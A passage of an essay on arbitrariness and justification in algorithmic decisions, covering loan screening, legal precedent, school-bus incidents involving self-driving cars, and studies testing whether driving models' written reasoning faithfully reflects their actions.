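Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, writing about algorithms that screen borrowers and job applicants, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. They take the complaint that a screening tool is arbitrary to mean that it serves its owner's aims badly. A lender who rejects sound borrowers for an irrelevant reason loses money, but does not owe it to the borrowers to be good at making money. Creel and Hellman think the demand to treat like cases alike either requires consistent use of the tool, which an algorithm provides anyway, or repeats the complaint that the tool serves its owner's aims badly. They make exceptions where other rights are at stake, for example when an employer has promised to use certain criteria.

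Their view changes when many firms rely on the same tool, or on tools trained on the same data. An applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects then has no other firm to turn to. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. They suggest keeping several equally good models and choosing one at random for each decision, so that the same people aren't rejected every time.

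Their tolerance of single arbitrary decisions doesn't apply to school buses. A child in the road has a claim to safety that doesn't depend on the company's aims, and the law provides a criterion that a private lender lacks. Their worry about scale still applies, because a whole fleet may run one policy. If something about a particular stop triggers a fault, the children there may face it every school day.

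Random choice is a much worse remedy on the road. Suppose each of ten policies always fails at a different one of ten bus stops. Picking a policy at random for each trip replaces certain failure at one stop with a 10% chance of failure at each of the ten, so the expected number of failures stays the same. The fault would also be harder for engineers to locate, since it would no longer recur in one place.

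### How courts distinguish precedents

Courts must follow earlier decisions, called precedents, unless they can distinguish the new case by pointing to a difference that justifies a different result. John Horty's "reason model" describes which differences allow this. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) illustrates the model with passengers who want to bring animals onto a plane.

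In the model, a case consists of factors that each favour one side, an outcome, and the reason the court gave. For example, an airline refuses to carry a passenger's crocodile. The animal is on a leash or in a cage, which favours the passenger, but it poses a safety or hygiene risk, which favours the airline. By ruling for the airline because of the risk, the court ranks the risk above the restraint.

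The next passenger has a dog that is also on a leash and also a risk, but it is an assistance animal. The first court ranked the risk above the leash, so the leash cannot justify a ruling for this passenger. A court can still rule for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal. That factor favours the passenger and was missing from the first case, so ranking it above the risk is consistent with the first ruling.

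Applied to driving, the model is stricter than Lipton's difference condition. A car that stopped for one school bus could pass the next only if a new factor favoured going, such as a police officer waving it through. A difference in roof colour would not justify passing, even if it caused the car to behave differently, because roof colour favours neither stopping nor going.

The model takes the list of factors, and the side each one favours, as given, so it organises a standard that must come from outside the model. It also needs adjustment to handle quantities that come in degrees, such as speed and distance. Prakken's *Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* criticises Horty's extension of the model to such quantities and offers an alternative.

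Mullins raises a different problem, which is that courts sometimes escape a precedent by reinterpreting it. A later court might say that the assistance dog won partly because it was on a leash, even though the first court never gave that reason. Mullins proves that if courts can do this without limit, their stated reasons bind no one, and a precedent controls only new cases at least as strong for the side that won. Mullins defends the reason model by looking for practical constraints on reinterpretation and treating it as a limited form of overruling.

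Engineers who defend a policy are also tempted to justify its behaviour by pointing to a difference between the cases, and they can always find one. For example, they can say that the car stopped for the first bus because the arm was out and the road was wet, and passed the second because the road was dry. To guard against this, investigators can list the relevant factors before they examine the incident, then test whether a wet road changes the car's behaviour around other buses.

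### Left or right, unnamed cues and wrong predictions

Suppose a box lies in the middle lane and both neighbouring lanes are equally clear. The car passes on the left one day and on the right the next, and tests trace the difference to a shadow. The distinction is arbitrary, because the shadow is no reason to prefer either side, but it is harmless. The car does have a good reason to choose a side, since steering between the two would hit the box. A deterministic policy would still violate Dwork and colleagues' condition here, while one that tossed a coin would satisfy it. Only the set of actions the car may choose from needs a justification, and passing a stopped school bus isn't in that set, however the car makes its choice.

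Consistency in choosing between two safe actions can still matter if other people rely on it. If a company's cars always pass on the left, drivers nearby may come to expect it, and past behaviour then becomes a reason of the kind Peters describes.

A useful cue that nobody can put into words is harder to judge. For example, a policy might slow beside certain parked cars. The effect repeats, and swaps trace it to a faint pattern in part of the image, which has the same effect in hundreds of scenes. Pedestrians step out more often where the pattern appears, but nobody can say what it depicts. It seems too strict to deny that this is a reason just because nobody can state it, since experienced drivers also slow down for things they cannot name.

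Spurious cues also succeed in the training data, though, so the pattern should predict pedestrians in new recordings from cities and cameras not used in training. It should still do so when the scenes being compared have the same traffic, light and type of street. If it does, there is a safety reason to act on it, at least where a mistake does little harm, such as slowing down unnecessarily and losing a few seconds. The same evidence would not justify driving past a stop arm, and nobody can foresee when an unnamed cue will stop working.

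Waymo reported a defect in which its cars drove away from stopped school buses because the software wrongly predicted that the cars were in the way. Moving out of the way of a bus is a sensible rule. But if the cars that stayed and the cars that left were in equivalent positions, they behaved differently only because of a false prediction, which explains the difference but doesn't justify it.

The software also had a second fault, which a correct prediction would not have prevented. A car must wait while a school bus's signals are on, even if it really is in the bus's way, but before Waymo's fix the software prioritized moving out of the way. Asking only whether the rule was reasonable would have missed both faults, so the question about reasons has to cover whether the rule's condition was true and whether another duty outweighed the rule.

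### Policies that write out their reasons

A court publishes its reason, so others can check it against the law. Some recent driving policies also appear to give reasons. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a short text such as "slow down for the red traffic light", and outputs a path for the car. If the text gave the policy's real reason, an investigator could just compare the reasons for two buses.

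According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the steps in such a text must affect the conclusion, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or law. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves driving from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. Under the paper's strictest definition of faithfulness, changing "keep lane" to "turn right" in the text must produce a right turn, and the image must not be able to restore the original action by any other route.

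Some designs cannot meet that definition. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models that produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. They are designed this way because writing sentences takes too long for real-time driving.

Where the path can depend on the text, experimenters can edit the text and see what happens. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They kept the images fixed and reversed the decision in the text, replaced it with a decision from another scene, deleted the text or filled its place with dots. Because any rewording can disturb a model slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. If a is the path from the original text,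 the effect of an edit is

(distance from a to the path after the edit) − (distance from a to the path after the paraphrase)

For scale, they compared each effect with what happened when they blanked out the cameras.

| Model | Largest effect of changing the meaning, as a share of the camera effect | Paths that went the way the text said, left or right |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | About 10% | 187 of 202 and 66 of 74, on two sets of scenes |
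| ORION | About 4% | Too few to judge |
| Alpamayo-R1 | About 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 71 of 155 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than most changes to its meaning did. AutoVLA's text still predicted its direction well, probably because the images and the driving instruction shape both the text and the path, so the two agree without one causing the other. Such text can help a passenger anticipate the car's movements, but it gives an investigator little reason to believe that the stated cause made the difference.

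The two Alpamayo models show the opposite pattern, with stronger effects from editing but agreement no better than a coin toss. Agreement may be low partly because Manalu and colleagues measured direction by the side on which the path ended. On a road that bends right, a car can move slightly left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it started. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) had people judge 150 texts from Alpamayo 1.5 and the paths that went with them. The judges rejected a third of the texts, mostly for claims about the scene that the images did not support. The path followed the text in 74 of the 100 sound cases.

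Other experiments also find a loose connection between a model's written reasoning and its driving. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), a small sideways error in the text input about the car's own state led to very unsafe paths while the written reasoning stayed correct. When Manalu and colleagues erased from the images an object that the model had named as its reason, the new text no longer cited the object, but the new path did not always follow the new text. In *VLADriveBench* (2026), Yu and colleagues let three models drive in the CARLA simulator and found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influenced its actions and ORION's did not. The result probably overstates how much Alpamayo's reasoning influences ordinary driving, because the model had not trained on CARLA's artificial images and may have relied on the text more than usual.

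Training can somewhat strengthen the connection between a policy's stated reasons and its actions. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a model when its description of the scene, its justification, its decision and its path agreed with each other. All four agreed in 61.4% of German test scenes, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. They then inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model gave a suitable reason and a matching path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a difference of about two scenes. They also proved that agreement is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a policy can produce an account that is consistent with its path but compute the path some other way.

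Disagreement between text and path is still a useful warning. Among the sound texts that Yu and colleagues examined, 7 of the 26 paths that departed from the text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that followed it. A sudden change in the text can also be a warning, but *Lost in Fog* (2026) found that it caught only 63.3% of large deviations under severe camera noise, because the model kept writing fluent explanations while its path failed.

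For a congruent question, an investigator can exchange the two texts. If the car wrote "stop, the arm is out" at one bus and "proceed, the bus is leaving" at the other, the investigator puts each text into the other scene. If the actions don't follow the texts, the written reasons do not explain the difference. If they do follow, the investigator has learned that the words "stop" and "proceed" affect the car's actions, but not whether the clauses about the arm and the bus do. The edits by Manalu and colleagues have the same limitation, because they changed the stated decision, often together with its cause. In a further test, the investigator would change only the stated cause, let the model write the decision that follows, and check whether both the decision and the path change.

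A faithful explanation can still give a bad reason. For example, it might be accurate that a policy drove on because the bus had a blue roof, but traffic law would still require it to stop.
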